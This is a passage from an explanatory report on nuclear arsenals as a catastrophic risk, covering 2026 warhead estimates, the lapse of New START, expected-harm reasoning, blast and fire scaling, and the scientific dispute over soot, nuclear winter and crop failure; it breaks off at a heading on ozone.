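# Nuclear Weapons Stockpiles as a Catastrophic Risk, and How Far Reductions Would Lower It

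## Nuclear arsenals and how their risk is measured

Nuclear weapons are explosives that get their energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei (fission) or, in more powerful designs, from using a fission explosion to fuse light nuclei as well. Nine states own them: Russia and the United States, which have by far the most, followed by China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Together they had about 12,187 in January 2026, roughly a sixth of the Cold War peak. The danger these weapons pose depends on how likely a nuclear war is and how much harm it would do, and reducing their number could lower one while raising the other.

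### Warheads, delivery systems and targets

The warhead is the part of the weapon that explodes, and its yield is the energy of the explosion, measured in thousands of tons (kilotons, kt) or millions of tons (megatons, Mt) of TNT. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 had a yield of about 15 kt. Most warheads in the large arsenals are several times more powerful. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a yearly survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists 90 kt for the most common US submarine warhead, 455 kt for the most powerful one, and between 100 and 800 kt for the warheads on Russia's long-range missiles. The United States also has a few 8 kt submarine warheads and a bomb with yields from 0.3 to 50 kt. India and Pakistan reached yields of up to 12 kt in their 1998 tests and may have developed more powerful warheads since. Two arsenals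 with the same number of warheads can therefore differ greatly in explosive power.

Strategic weapons can reach an opponent's homeland from another continent. They travel on long-range bombers, submarine-launched ballistic missiles, or intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) based in underground silos or on mobile launchers. Non-strategic, or tactical, weapons have shorter ranges. Russia has about 1,794 of them and the United States about 200. One missile can carry several warheads, each with its own target. US submarine missiles carry four or five warheads on average but have room for eight. Each of the 400 US ICBMs carries one, although about half could carry three. This spare room lets a government deploy many more warheads without building more missiles.

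Counterforce targeting aims at the enemy's weapons and military command, while countervalue targeting aims at its cities and industry. The choice affects how many warheads a state thinks it needs, because the number of silos and bomber bases grows whenever the opponent builds more, but the number of large cities hardly changes. It also affects behaviour in a crisis. Kristensen and Korda point out that a single missile with multiple warheads could destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. Leaders who fear such a strike may feel pressure to fire first.

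### Counting warheads

Russia has 5,420, 4,400 or 1,796 warheads, depending on which are counted. Its total inventory of 5,420 includes every intact warhead it owns, even retired ones awaiting dismantlement. Its military stockpile excludes the retired ones, leaving 4,400 warheads available for use. More than half of these are in central storage and would need some preparation, such as installing components, before they could be fired. Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

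Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had a total inventory of 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles, including 4,012 that were deployed. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. In *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, Kristensen and Norris (2013) described high alert for US and Russian missiles as readiness to launch 5 to 15 minutes after an order.

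| State | Deployed | Stored | Military stockpile | Retired | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | – | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 | – | 170 |
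| Israel | – | 90 | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 | – | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

*Estimates for January 2026 from Kristensen and Korda. A dash means nil, negligible or not available.*

These estimates vary in quality. The US government declassified its own stockpile figure for September 2023 (3,748), so the American estimate is based on official data, while Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that Russia's stockpile held about 4,600 warheads. Kristensen and Korda think the true number is closer to 4,400, a difference almost as large as the British stockpile. Governments are also becoming more secretive. Britain stopped publishing its numbers in 2021, and France announced in 2026 that it would do the same.

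### The long decline and its likely end

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, built about 97 per cent of the more than 125,000 warheads produced by 2013. NTI, a US non-profit organisation that works on nuclear dangers, credits several treaties with helping to bring the total down. They deserve somewhat less credit than NTI gives them, because most of the reduction took place in the 1990s, well before the most recent agreements, and because, as Kristensen and Norris note, arms control treaties have traditionally not required countries to destroy warheads and have not covered those in storage.

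More recently, the fall has come mainly from dismantling retired warheads. The total inventory dropped from more than 17,000 in 2013 to 12,187 in 2026, while military stockpiles, the warheads available for use in a war, dropped only from a little over 10,000 to 9,745.

SIPRI expects even the total inventory to start rising in the coming years, because dismantlement is slowing while states deploy new warheads faster. In its figures for 2025, the number of retired US and Russian warheads awaiting dismantlement fell by 265, but the total inventory fell by only 54. Much of the difference comes from changes in counting. Kristensen and Korda raised their estimate of Russia's stockpile by about 90, largely after reassessing its tactical weapons, and 80 retired French warheads were added to the count. The estimated arsenals of China, India and North Korea grew by a combined 40 warheads. New production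 has therefore not yet overtaken dismantlement, and the forecast is based mostly on governments' plans.

Those plans call for larger arsenals. President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal in March 2026, Britain has raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260, and North Korea has enough fissile material for at least 30 more warheads. China's arsenal is growing fastest. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States has in its stockpile now. At the 2025 rate of dismantlement, the backlog of retired warheads would be gone in about nine years.

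### Arms control after New START

New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited the two largest arsenals for fifteen years. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total, deployed or not. The warhead limit was about 30 per cent below the 2,200 allowed by a 2002 treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The treaty did not cover stored or tactical weapons. Each bomber counted as one warhead, even a B-52H with room for 20 nuclear cruise missiles. SIPRI's totals for deployed warheads exceed 1,550 mainly because they include the weapons at bomber bases.

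Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over US support for Ukraine, and both sides stopped exchanging data. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the US State Department nevertheless found no large-scale activity above the limits, but thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States had not responded to President Vladimir Putin's offer to informally keep to the treaty's central limits for another year. President Donald Trump wanted a new treaty, and US officials wanted the talks to cover Russia's tactical weapons and China's growing force, but China declined to take part. Russia's foreign minister said in February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long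 as the United States did, but no inspections verify its compliance.

The United States and Russia could both deploy more warheads fairly quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 to its submarines over many months and could load its bombers within days or weeks. Russia could add about 400 to its ICBMs and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both countries filled every missile and bomber, their deployed forces could nearly double, although the Federation considers a full upload highly unlikely. The extra warheads would come from storage, so the number deployed would rise without changing the size of the military stockpile.

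By late September the Kremlin was complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November the Chinese, Russian and US presidents met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no cuts, limits or dates. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that China has consistently rejected three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller, and that Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration would not force anyone to comply.

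### Expected harm

In the US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), risk involves uncertainty both about undesirable events and about their outcomes. Yearly expected harm joins the two in a single number. For each kind of nuclear war, one multiplies the chance that it happens in a given year by the harm it would do, and then adds up the results:

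H = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Here p is the yearly chance of one kind of war and h is its harm, for instance in deaths. The sum has to run over kinds of war because they differ so much. The four scenarios in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) range from a single detonation to large exchanges. Each p is a product of conditional probabilities. To take invented figures, if a grave crisis has a 5 per cent chance of occurring in a year, such a crisis has a 4 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, and nuclear use has a 50 per cent chance of growing into all-out war, then the yearly chance of all-out war is 0.1 per cent.

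The number of warheads most clearly affects how much harm a war could do, since fewer warheads can burn fewer cities. It may also affect the chance of war. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Cuts could make war more likely if they make that threat less convincing, or less likely if large forces on alert create more chances for error. The number of warheads can also change the kind of war states would fight. A government with thousands of warheads can plan strikes on silos and bases, while one with a few dozen can threaten little except cities, so a deep cut might lead to fewer explosions but more deaths from each.

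These effects can pull against each other, as a second set of invented figures makes plain:

| Case | Yearly chance of all-out war | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large arsenals | 0.1% | 1 billion | 1,000,000 |
| Small arsenals, war twice as likely | 0.2% | 200 million | 400,000 |
| Small arsenals, war six times as likely | 0.6% | 200 million | 1,200,000 |

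A cut that reduces the harm from a war to a fifth lowers expected harm unless it makes war more than five times as likely. Smaller wars also count, but a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of a war that kills one million people adds only 5,000 expected deaths a year. With figures like these, rare large wars account for nearly all expected deaths.

Which warheads a country scraps also matters. The harm from a nuclear war depends on which warheads would reach their targets and on their yields. Scrapping a retired warhead would do almost nothing to reduce the harm from a war fought this year, though it leaves fewer warheads that could be returned to service later.

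A global catastrophe is a loss of life on a world scale, short of extinction, though writers set the threshold at different numbers of deaths. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, a study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, firmly classes nuclear war as a global catastrophe and criticises claims that it is existential as careless. Much of that dispute is about nuclear winter, the severe cooling and darkening that smoke from burning cities could cause. The distinction also affects estimates of the harm, because a count of deaths among people now alive leaves out everyone who would have lived after them.

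Risk reduction covers any measure that makes nuclear war less likely or less harmful, including some, such as taking missiles off high alert, that leave every warhead in existence. Deep cuts would reduce the number of warheads from thousands to hundreds or fewer. Abolition, the goal of the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, means having none, under rules meant to keep the number at zero. Even then, some chance of nuclear war would remain, because states could rebuild their weapons. The United States alone stores nearly 20,000 plutonium cores, most of them from dismantled warheads.

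## Blast, fire and the smoke from burning cities

The immediate harm from a nuclear war depends on the area each warhead destroys and how many people live there. Fires add to the deaths, and their smoke could harm countries that no warhead hit. Physicists can calculate the blast from one explosion fairly well, but estimates of how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere differ enormously.

### A single detonation

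A nuclear explosion in the lower atmosphere releases about 35 per cent of its energy as heat and light, 50 per cent as blast and 15 per cent as nuclear radiation, according to the 2025 report of the National Academies. The heat arrives first and can burn skin and ignite paper and fabric kilometres away. A 20 kt warhead gives off most of its heat within 1.6 seconds and a 1 Mt warhead within 8.7 seconds. The heat weakens with the square of the distance, and haze, hills and buildings block some of it. When Marrs and colleagues (2007) simulated a 10 kt explosion in San Francisco, the shadows of buildings greatly reduced the area hot enough to catch fire.

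The blast wave, a front of compressed air, arrives next. Wood-framed houses collapse when the pressure rises about 34 kilopascals (5 pounds per square inch) above normal, and a rise about twice as large reduces most buildings to rubble. The wave can blow out flames that the heat has just lit, but it also starts new fires by breaking gas lines and electrical equipment. By one estimate, more than half of the fires in Hiroshima began this way.

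Prompt radiation, mostly neutrons and gamma rays, reaches people within a minute of the explosion. Air absorbs it strongly, so its lethal range grows slowly with yield. It matters most for small weapons, because anyone close enough to a large explosion to receive a fatal dose would probably die from the heat or blast anyway.

Fallout is the radioactive material that falls to the ground after a nuclear explosion. If the fireball touches the ground, it vaporises soil and debris and carries them upward, where they mix with the radioactive remains of the bomb. The larger particles land within about a day, mostly downwind, while the finest can travel around the world. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which reproduces a Cold War study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, describes the long-term fallout hazard from air bursts alone as trivial compared with the other consequences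 of an attack.

Attackers choose the height of the explosion to suit the target. To cause heavy blast damage over the widest area, a 100 kt warhead should explode about 850 metres up, far above the 350 metres or so below which fallout becomes a serious problem. But missile silos are built of concrete and steel that can withstand any pressure except that of an explosion on or very near the ground. An attack on silos in the countryside might therefore kill few people by blast and still spread lethal fallout over towns hundreds of kilometres downwind.

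### Why many small warheads destroy more than one large one

The radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of the yield:

r = r₁ × W^(1/3)

Here W is the yield in kilotons and r₁ is the radius for a 1 kt explosion. The cube root appears because the energy spreads through a volume of air. The damaged area is proportional to the square of the radius, so it grows with the two-thirds power of the yield. For example, a warhead with 1,000 times the yield destroys only 100 times the area.

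Dividing the same explosive power among more warheads therefore destroys a larger area. If n equal warheads replace a single one, the total area destroyed is multiplied by the cube root of n, as long as the damaged areas do not overlap.

| One megaton divided into | Heavy blast damage | Area where fires could start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 warhead of 1 Mt | 25 km² | 326 km² |
| 2 warheads of 500 kt | 31 km² | 388 km² |
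| 10 warheads of 100 kt | 53 km² | 527 km² |
| 50 warheads of 20 kt | 91 km² | 665 km² |

*Calculated from the National Academies' figures for air bursts over flat ground. Heavy blast damage means a pressure rise of at least 140 kilopascals; fires could start where the heat exceeds 12 calories per square centimetre.*

Total megatonnage is therefore a poor measure of an arsenal. As states replaced very large warheads with smaller, more accurate ones, megatonnage fell faster than the area their arsenals could destroy.

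The table also shows that a 1 Mt warhead could ignite an area 13 times as large as the area of heavy blast damage. Many war planners have nevertheless based their damage estimates on blast, which is easier to predict than fire.

### Deaths from the explosions themselves

Estimates of direct deaths depend mainly on how many warheads the modellers assume are aimed at cities. *Rapidly Expanding Nuclear Arsenals in Pakistan and India Portend Regional and Global Catastrophe* (Toon et al., 2019) estimates that a war in which India and Pakistan used 250 warheads against urban targets would kill 50 million people if the warheads were 15 kt and 125 million if they were 100 kt. A war like the National Academies' regional scenario would kill far fewer people, because only 20 of its 150 warheads explode in or near cities.

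The same problem affects estimates for a war between the United States and Russia. In *Plan A*, a 2019 simulation from Princeton University, both sides first attack military targets and then fire five to ten warheads at each of the other's 30 largest cities and economic centres. About 34 million people die within hours, not counting deaths from fallout. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimate 360 million direct deaths in a war in which 4,400 warheads of 100 kt burn cities in several countries. Neither figure is a forecast, because nobody outside the governments concerned knows the real target lists, and leaders might not follow them.

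Fallout could add millions of deaths. The Office of Technology Assessment reported estimates of 2 to 20 million American deaths from an attack limited to US nuclear forces, most of them from fallout. The range is wide because the toll depends on the wind, the height of the explosions and how many people find shelter. In the study on Atomic Archive, a much larger attack, with 3,325 weapons on military and economic targets, later causes 1 to 5.5 million cancer deaths in the United States. Those weapons have a combined yield of 6,500 Mt, about eight times the total used by both sides in the National Academies' largest scenario.

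### How a burning city becomes soot in the stratosphere

Soot, the black carbon in smoke, absorbs sunlight. How long it stays in the air depends on its height. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and snow remove most smoke within about a week. The stratosphere, the layer above, begins about 7 km up at the poles and 16 to 18 km up at the equator. It has almost no rain, so soot can remain there for years and spread around the world.

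Soot injection, the mass of soot that reaches the upper atmosphere, is a product of five terms:

soot injection = area burned × fuel per area × share burned × soot per unit of fuel × share lofted high

The first four terms come from a method Seiler and Crutzen devised in 1980 for forest and grass fires. The National Academies recommend this method for finding out why studies disagree. The last term is needed because most of the soot may never rise high enough to matter.

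Both cases below assume that 100 warheads of 20 kt explode over cities and that each burns 13.3 km². The low case uses 14 kg of fuel per square metre, the bottom of the average range for US cities, and the soot that researchers have measured from burning buildings. Its lofting figure comes from *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020), which found that about 9 per cent of the smoke from a fire in dry air and light wind rose above 9 km. The high case uses the amount of fuel that a German fire chief reported for Hamburg, which burned in a firestorm in 1943. It also uses two assumptions from Toon's group, that each kilogram of fuel produces 20 g of soot and that rain removes only a fifth of the rising soot.

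| Term | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Area burned | 1,330 km² | 1,330 km² |
| Fuel per square metre | 14 kg | 156 kg |
| Share burned | 50% | 100% |
| Soot per kilogram of fuel | 7.7 g | 20 g |
| Share lofted high | 9% | 80% |
| Soot injection | 0.0065 Tg | 3.3 Tg |

The high result is about 500 times the low one, although no single input differs by more than a factor of about 11. Fuel and lofting account for most of the gap. If one is at the high end, the other probably is too, because more fuel makes a hotter fire, which sends its smoke higher.

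The result could fall outside the range of these two cases, because larger warheads would burn more and fires as small as the one in Nagasaki would burn much less. The low case may also understate lofting, since it leaves out the period after the first hour and a half, when sunlight heats the soot and makes the surrounding air rise. If only 20 of the warheads hit cities, as in the National Academies' regional scenario, the high result falls to 0.7 Tg.

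### The dispute over soot

The modern argument began with Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan (1983), whose initials gave their paper the name TTAPS. They studied a 5,000 Mt war between the superpowers with a one-dimensional model of the atmosphere, which could calculate temperatures at different heights but could not simulate winds. They assumed 100 kg of fuel per square metre in city centres, all of which burned, and 30 kg in the suburbs, half of which burned. In their scenario, urban fires consumed 4,950 Tg of fuel and produced about 46 Tg of soot. Only about 3.5 Tg of the soot reached the stratosphere, so the forecast of a nuclear winter relied on a large amount of smoke, much of it fairly low in the atmosphere.

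Toon and colleagues later argued that a far smaller war could do serious damage if its smoke rose higher. In 2007 they estimated fuel from population, at 11 tonnes per person, and found that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on Indian and Pakistani cities could inject up to about 5 Tg of smoke. Their 2019 study, with more and larger warheads, raised this to 16–36 Tg. They assumed that a firestorm burns all the fuel in the ignition zone, and that a fire that moves with the wind burns half of it.

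These inputs are open to challenge. A study of Washington, DC, found between 3.2 and 37.9 tonnes of fuel per person in different types of district, so a single average can be badly wrong for the places a warhead would hit. The 20 g of soot per kilogram is 2.6 times the average for burning buildings and about 40 times the average for forest fires. But measurements of burning oil from the Deepwater Horizon spill gave 39 to 53 g, so a refinery or fuel depot could exceed Toon's average.

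Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, tried to calculate what Toon's group had assumed. They simulated the fire from a single explosion, modelling both the spread of flames and the rise of smoke, then applied the result to 100 explosions in India and Pakistan. They used satellite images of part of Atlanta to estimate the fuel, which averaged about 9 kg per square metre. The simulated air was dry and stable, with a wind of 6 metres per second. Most of the smoke stayed low, and they found little risk of significant global cooling.

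However, their assumption that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot raised their soot estimate. The National Academies treat this as equivalent to 1,000 g of soot per kilogram of fuel. Even so, their worst case produced only 3.69 Tg, including the soot that stayed low in the atmosphere. With Toon's 20 g per kilogram, the total would be about 0.07 Tg. The low result therefore comes from the small amount of fuel at least as much as from the behaviour of the plume.

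Robock, Toon and Bardeen criticized that fuel estimate in a 2019 comment. They pointed out that the simulated explosion was over the area of a suburban country club, where the target zone held only about 1.4 kg of fuel per square metre. That is a fair objection to using the simulation for the centre of Karachi or Mumbai. In their reply, Reisner and colleagues ran the model with about 726 kg per square metre, more than four times the figure for Hamburg. This time the fire became a firestorm, but only about 6 per cent of the soot rose high. Either firestorms loft less soot than Toon's group assumes, or the model makes plumes too weak.

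Wagman and colleagues (2020), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, did the most to narrow the disagreement. They also studied 100 explosions in South Asia, but varied the amount of fuel. With 10 kg of fuel per square metre, close to the Los Alamos figure, the smoke stayed in the lower and middle troposphere, where rain soon removed it, and the effect on climate was negligible. With 160 kg, much of the smoke rose to the upper troposphere or higher, and the climate cooled. Two groups that reached opposite conclusions could therefore both be right about the kind of city each had assumed.

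Reisner's group argues that Indian and Pakistani cities consist largely of concrete and would not burn like wartime Hamburg. Surveys in the Indian city of Kanpur in the early 1990s found an average of 30 kg of fuel per square metre of floor in homes and 19 kg in offices. At the rate for homes, a district of three-storey houses covering half the ground would hold 45 kg per square metre of land. This rough estimate is several times the Los Alamos figure and less than a third of Livermore's highest. Concrete rubble might also bury some of the fuel and keep it from burning.

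Moisture is the other large influence, because water vapour rising in a plume condenses into cloud and releases heat, which drives the plume higher. Redfern and colleagues, whose team included Toon, tested this with a weather model and a fire model designed for wildland. They simulated circular fires 2 and 4 km in radius that burned for 90 minutes, with 13 kg of fuel per square metre, about as much as heavy logging debris. In the smaller fire, 9 per cent of the smoke rose above 9 km in dry air, and 31 per cent did at 75 per cent humidity. In dry air with a wind of 7.5 metres per second, the share fell to 0.01 per cent.

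The fuel in these simulations was only slightly heavier than in Reisner's, so the dry air at Los Alamos probably mattered too. But there is reason to be cautious about Redfern's numbers, because logging debris burns faster than a city, which gives the smoke a strong early push, and the model didn't directly simulate rain washing smoke out of the air.

Tarshish and Romps (2022) reached a stronger conclusion, stated in their title, *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*. They gave simulated plumes the heat of a firestorm, without modeling the fuel, and compared dry air with moist air. The plumes in dry air did not reach the stratosphere, but heat from condensation could lift those in moist air into it. Simulations in dry air are therefore weaker evidence that smoke would stay out of the stratosphere. How much soot would reach it remains uncertain, because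 the clouds that lift a plume also produce rain, and the National Academies call the removal of smoke by rain a major unknown.

### What real fires can show

The bombing of Hiroshima showed that one small nuclear weapon can start a firestorm, in which many fires merge, draw in air from all sides and burn nearly everything within reach. The firestorm there burned about 11.4 km². Three days later, a more powerful bomb burned only about a quarter of that area in Nagasaki, where hills blocked some of the heat and there was less to burn. Estimates that assume a firestorm after every explosion, as most climate studies do, are therefore too high.

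A commonly used rule is that a firestorm needs at least 40 kg of fuel per square metre, fire in half the buildings, wind below 3.6 metres per second and an area of at least 1.3 km². Average US cities have only 14 to 21 kg per square metre, though dense centres may have enough. The Cold War study on Atomic Archive reported a view that American and Soviet cities had too little fuel for firestorms. However, the rule is weak evidence because it rests on a handful of wartime fires. Rodden and colleagues (1965) took the fuel minimum from their estimate for Hiroshima. A conflagration, which spreads along a front, needs less fuel than a firestorm and might send smoke nearly as high.

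Less is known about the smoke from the Hamburg and Hiroshima fires. Estimates put the top of Hamburg's plume at 9 to 12 km, near the bottom of the stratosphere, but the height of Hiroshima's is still uncertain. Nobody measured how much soot either plume contained.

In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Carl Sagan, who co-wrote the TTAPS paper, had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in Asia. He was wrong. The smoke stayed below about 6 km, and most of it was gone within days or weeks. The episode shows that black smoke does not always rise into the stratosphere on its own. But it is a poor test of a burning city, because fires at separate wells scattered across a desert do not merge into one large column of hot air.

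Wildfires provide the best evidence of how smoke behaves once it is high in the atmosphere. The National Academies report that smoke from Australian bushfires rose from 14 to 30 km between January and March 2020 as sunlight warmed it. This confirms a step in nuclear winter that climate models had predicted. It is still uncertain whether a burning city would send its soot high enough for the process to begin.

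Wildfires also show that the total mass of soot is not enough to predict its effect on the climate. The world's fires emit about 1.9 to 3.9 Tg of soot in an ordinary year, close to the 5 Tg in Toon's smallest scenario, but they don't cause a nuclear winter because most of that soot stays low in the atmosphere and falls out quickly.

### The National Academies' assessment

In its defence legislation for 2021, the US Congress asked for a review of this research. A National Academies committee first examined classified models of the smoke from nuclear explosions, then reviewed the open literature on topics from fires to social effects. It offered four scenarios as common starting points for later studies, but did not run models of its own or estimate the scenarios' consequences.

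| Scenario | Warheads | In or near cities | On or near the ground | Total yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, United States and Russia | 2,000 | 400 | 1,080 | 815 Mt |
| Moderate, United States and China | 400 | 180 | 170 | 154 Mt |
| Regional, India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 | 0 | 3 Mt |
| Single warhead to show resolve | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 Mt |

*Totals calculated from the National Academies' figures for each type of warhead and target.*

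The committee considers the use of about half an arsenal more likely than the use of all of it. Some weapons would be in reserve or under repair, others would fail or be destroyed before launch, and leaders might stop before they had fired everything. This is reasonable, but "half" refers to deployed strategic warheads, not to whole stockpiles. The large scenario includes roughly half of the strategic warheads that New START allowed the United States and Russia to deploy, plus 500 shorter-range weapons. The total of 2,000 is about a quarter of the 8,100 warheads in their military stockpiles. The committee accepts that the true number in any of these wars could be less than half or more than double its figure.

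It also assumes that most warheads would be aimed at military targets outside cities. If that is right, studies that assume every warhead hits a dense city centre greatly overstate the amount of smoke. The assumption is hard to check, and a government could easily change its targets in the middle of a war.

The report leaves out radioactive fallout, which was outside the committee's instructions. This is a serious gap for the large scenario, because more than half of its warheads explode on or near the ground, where they produce the most fallout. The report therefore cannot fully describe the harm from the kind of war the committee treats as plausible. The committee estimates that the same explosions could also throw 5 to 12.5 Tg of fine dust into the stratosphere.

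The committee found that uncertainty is greatest about the fires and their emissions, and about how human societies would respond. It has more confidence in the physics of the steps in between. Most researchers agree that a large mass of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth, even if they disagree about how likely the soot is to get there.

### Do the results follow the employer?

*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) argues that the dispute has long been between scientists at universities and civilian agencies, who have generally found a grave danger to the climate, and sceptics who have worked mostly at Los Alamos and Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Threats to strike first become less credible if smoke from a successful strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests, and Ross thinks the weapons laboratories have an interest in avoiding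 that conclusion. He also complains that the laboratories, which have far greater resources, do not work with their civilian colleagues.

The pattern is real and is a good reason for the two camps to test the same cities with the same assumptions, but it is a weaker reason to reject either camp's results. Wagman's group at Livermore found global cooling in its simulations when the fires had enough fuel. Reisner assumed that all the carbon turned into soot, which made the danger look larger. Frankel, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the US military, concluded that the physical consequences of nuclear war have tended to be underestimated. Ross himself accepts that criticism of the civilian studies is often legitimate.

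The National Academies' report has ties to both sides. The agency that runs the weapons laboratories paid for it, and the National Academies list a Livermore scientist among the committee's 15 members. Most of the others came from universities, and one of them, Nicole Lovenduski, has published with Toon and Robock. The committee criticised high soot figures in the civilian studies and the lack of realistic chemistry in the Los Alamos model. Researchers can measure the fuel in a city and the soot from a burning building regardless of who employs them.

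A second assessment is due in 2027. The UN General Assembly voted in 2024 to set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, the first UN study of the subject since 1988. The panel's 21 members are to examine physical effects and social consequences at every scale from local to planetary. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from an organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, described the panel's work as still in progress in November 2026.

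## Cooling, crop failure and famine

Soot in the stratosphere can ruin harvests thousands of kilometres from the war that produced it. Because researchers disagree widely about how much soot would get there, climate modellers usually assume an amount and calculate its effects. Their two standard cases are 5 Tg, from a war between India and Pakistan, and 150 Tg, from a much larger war that burns cities in the United States, Russia and five other countries. If the lowest estimates of soot are right, neither amount would reach the stratosphere and the effect on the climate would be slight.

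### From smoke to cold

As sunlight heats the soot, the surrounding air rises and carries the soot higher. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with a Canadian climate model. In the simulation, with 20 Tg of soot over the United States and Russia, the air about 18 km up was on average 45 °C warmer than normal by June. The Earth's surface receives less sunlight and cools. Land cools more than the oceans, which store a great deal of heat. Rainfall also drops, because less water evaporates from a cooler surface and the warm air above makes it harder for moist air to rise.

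In Cheung's simulations, soot below about 15 km fell to 37 per cent of its peak within three months, while soot above that height took more than three years. Most of the soot never got that high, and more than two thirds of all the soot was gone within a year. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills and colleagues, 2014) gives a much longer time of 8.7 years for soot in the stratosphere after a war between India and Pakistan. Earlier models had given 4 to 6.5 years. How long a famine would last depends partly on which estimate is more accurate.

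The ground may not cool straight away. In a simulation by Cheung's group, 12 Tg of soot entered the atmosphere in January, and the world was about 0.4 °C warmer than normal in the first summer before it cooled. The hot smoke radiated heat downward, and the ground lost less heat to the stable air above it. No earlier study had reported such a warm summer, and the result may be specific to this model, which represents the stratosphere coarsely.

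### Why the effects are not proportional to the soot

Each extra teragram blocks less sunlight than the one before, because less sunlight is left to block. For an even layer of soot, roughly:

share of sunlight blocked = 1 − e^(−km)

Here m is the mass of soot and k measures how strongly each teragram absorbs light. If 5 Tg blocks 6 per cent of the light, 30 times as much soot would block about 84 per cent. The effect of additional soot levels off in a similar way in the climate simulations that Xia and colleagues (2022) used for their study of famine. Over farmland, 5 Tg reduces sunlight by 10 watts per square metre and 150 Tg by 130, so 30 times the soot blocks 13 times as much sunlight. The greatest cooling over farmland rises from 1.5 to 14.8 °C.

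With smaller amounts of soot, cooling can grow faster than the amount of soot, because a thicker cloud absorbs more heat and rises higher. When Cheung's group doubled the soot from 12 to 24 Tg, the amount reaching above 15 km rose from 2.0 to 5.2 Tg, and the cooling in years 6 to 15 more than tripled, from 0.17 to 0.62 °C.

Crops also have thresholds. A cool summer may slightly reduce a wheat field's yield, but the field produces nothing if winter arrives before the grain ripens.

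### The main climate simulations

In 2007 Alan Robock and two colleagues simulated a war between the United States and Russia with a climate model from NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. According to Ross, they found that the cooling could match or exceed that of the coldest period of the last ice age. In 2019 Coupe and colleagues repeated the 150 Tg case with WACCM4, a model that reaches much higher into the atmosphere, and got very similar results.

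The cold begins within weeks, affects both hemispheres and is deepest two to three years after the war, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), a review written for the UN panel on the effects of nuclear war. The 14.8 °C drop over farmland comes from the climate model WACCM4. During the last ice age the world was only about 5 °C colder than it is now, although that figure is an average that includes the oceans.

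Mills and colleagues found that 5 Tg of soot would cool the world by 1.6 °C and that some cooling would last for more than two decades. Cheung found a much weaker response to at least twice as much soot, which is hard to reconcile with that result. The difference may be partly because Cheung's soot entered the air over northern countries in midwinter, when the sun is too weak to lift it quickly. The models also differ in how they remove soot from the air. The Canadian model became unstable with more than about 40 Tg, so it cannot simulate the largest case.

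More independent tests would help. Jehn points out that few researchers work on nuclear winter and that many of their studies use the same simulations. The National Academies recommend that many groups run their models on the same cases, as climate scientists do for global warming. Nobody had set up such a comparison by early 2026.

### Ozone and ultraviolet light

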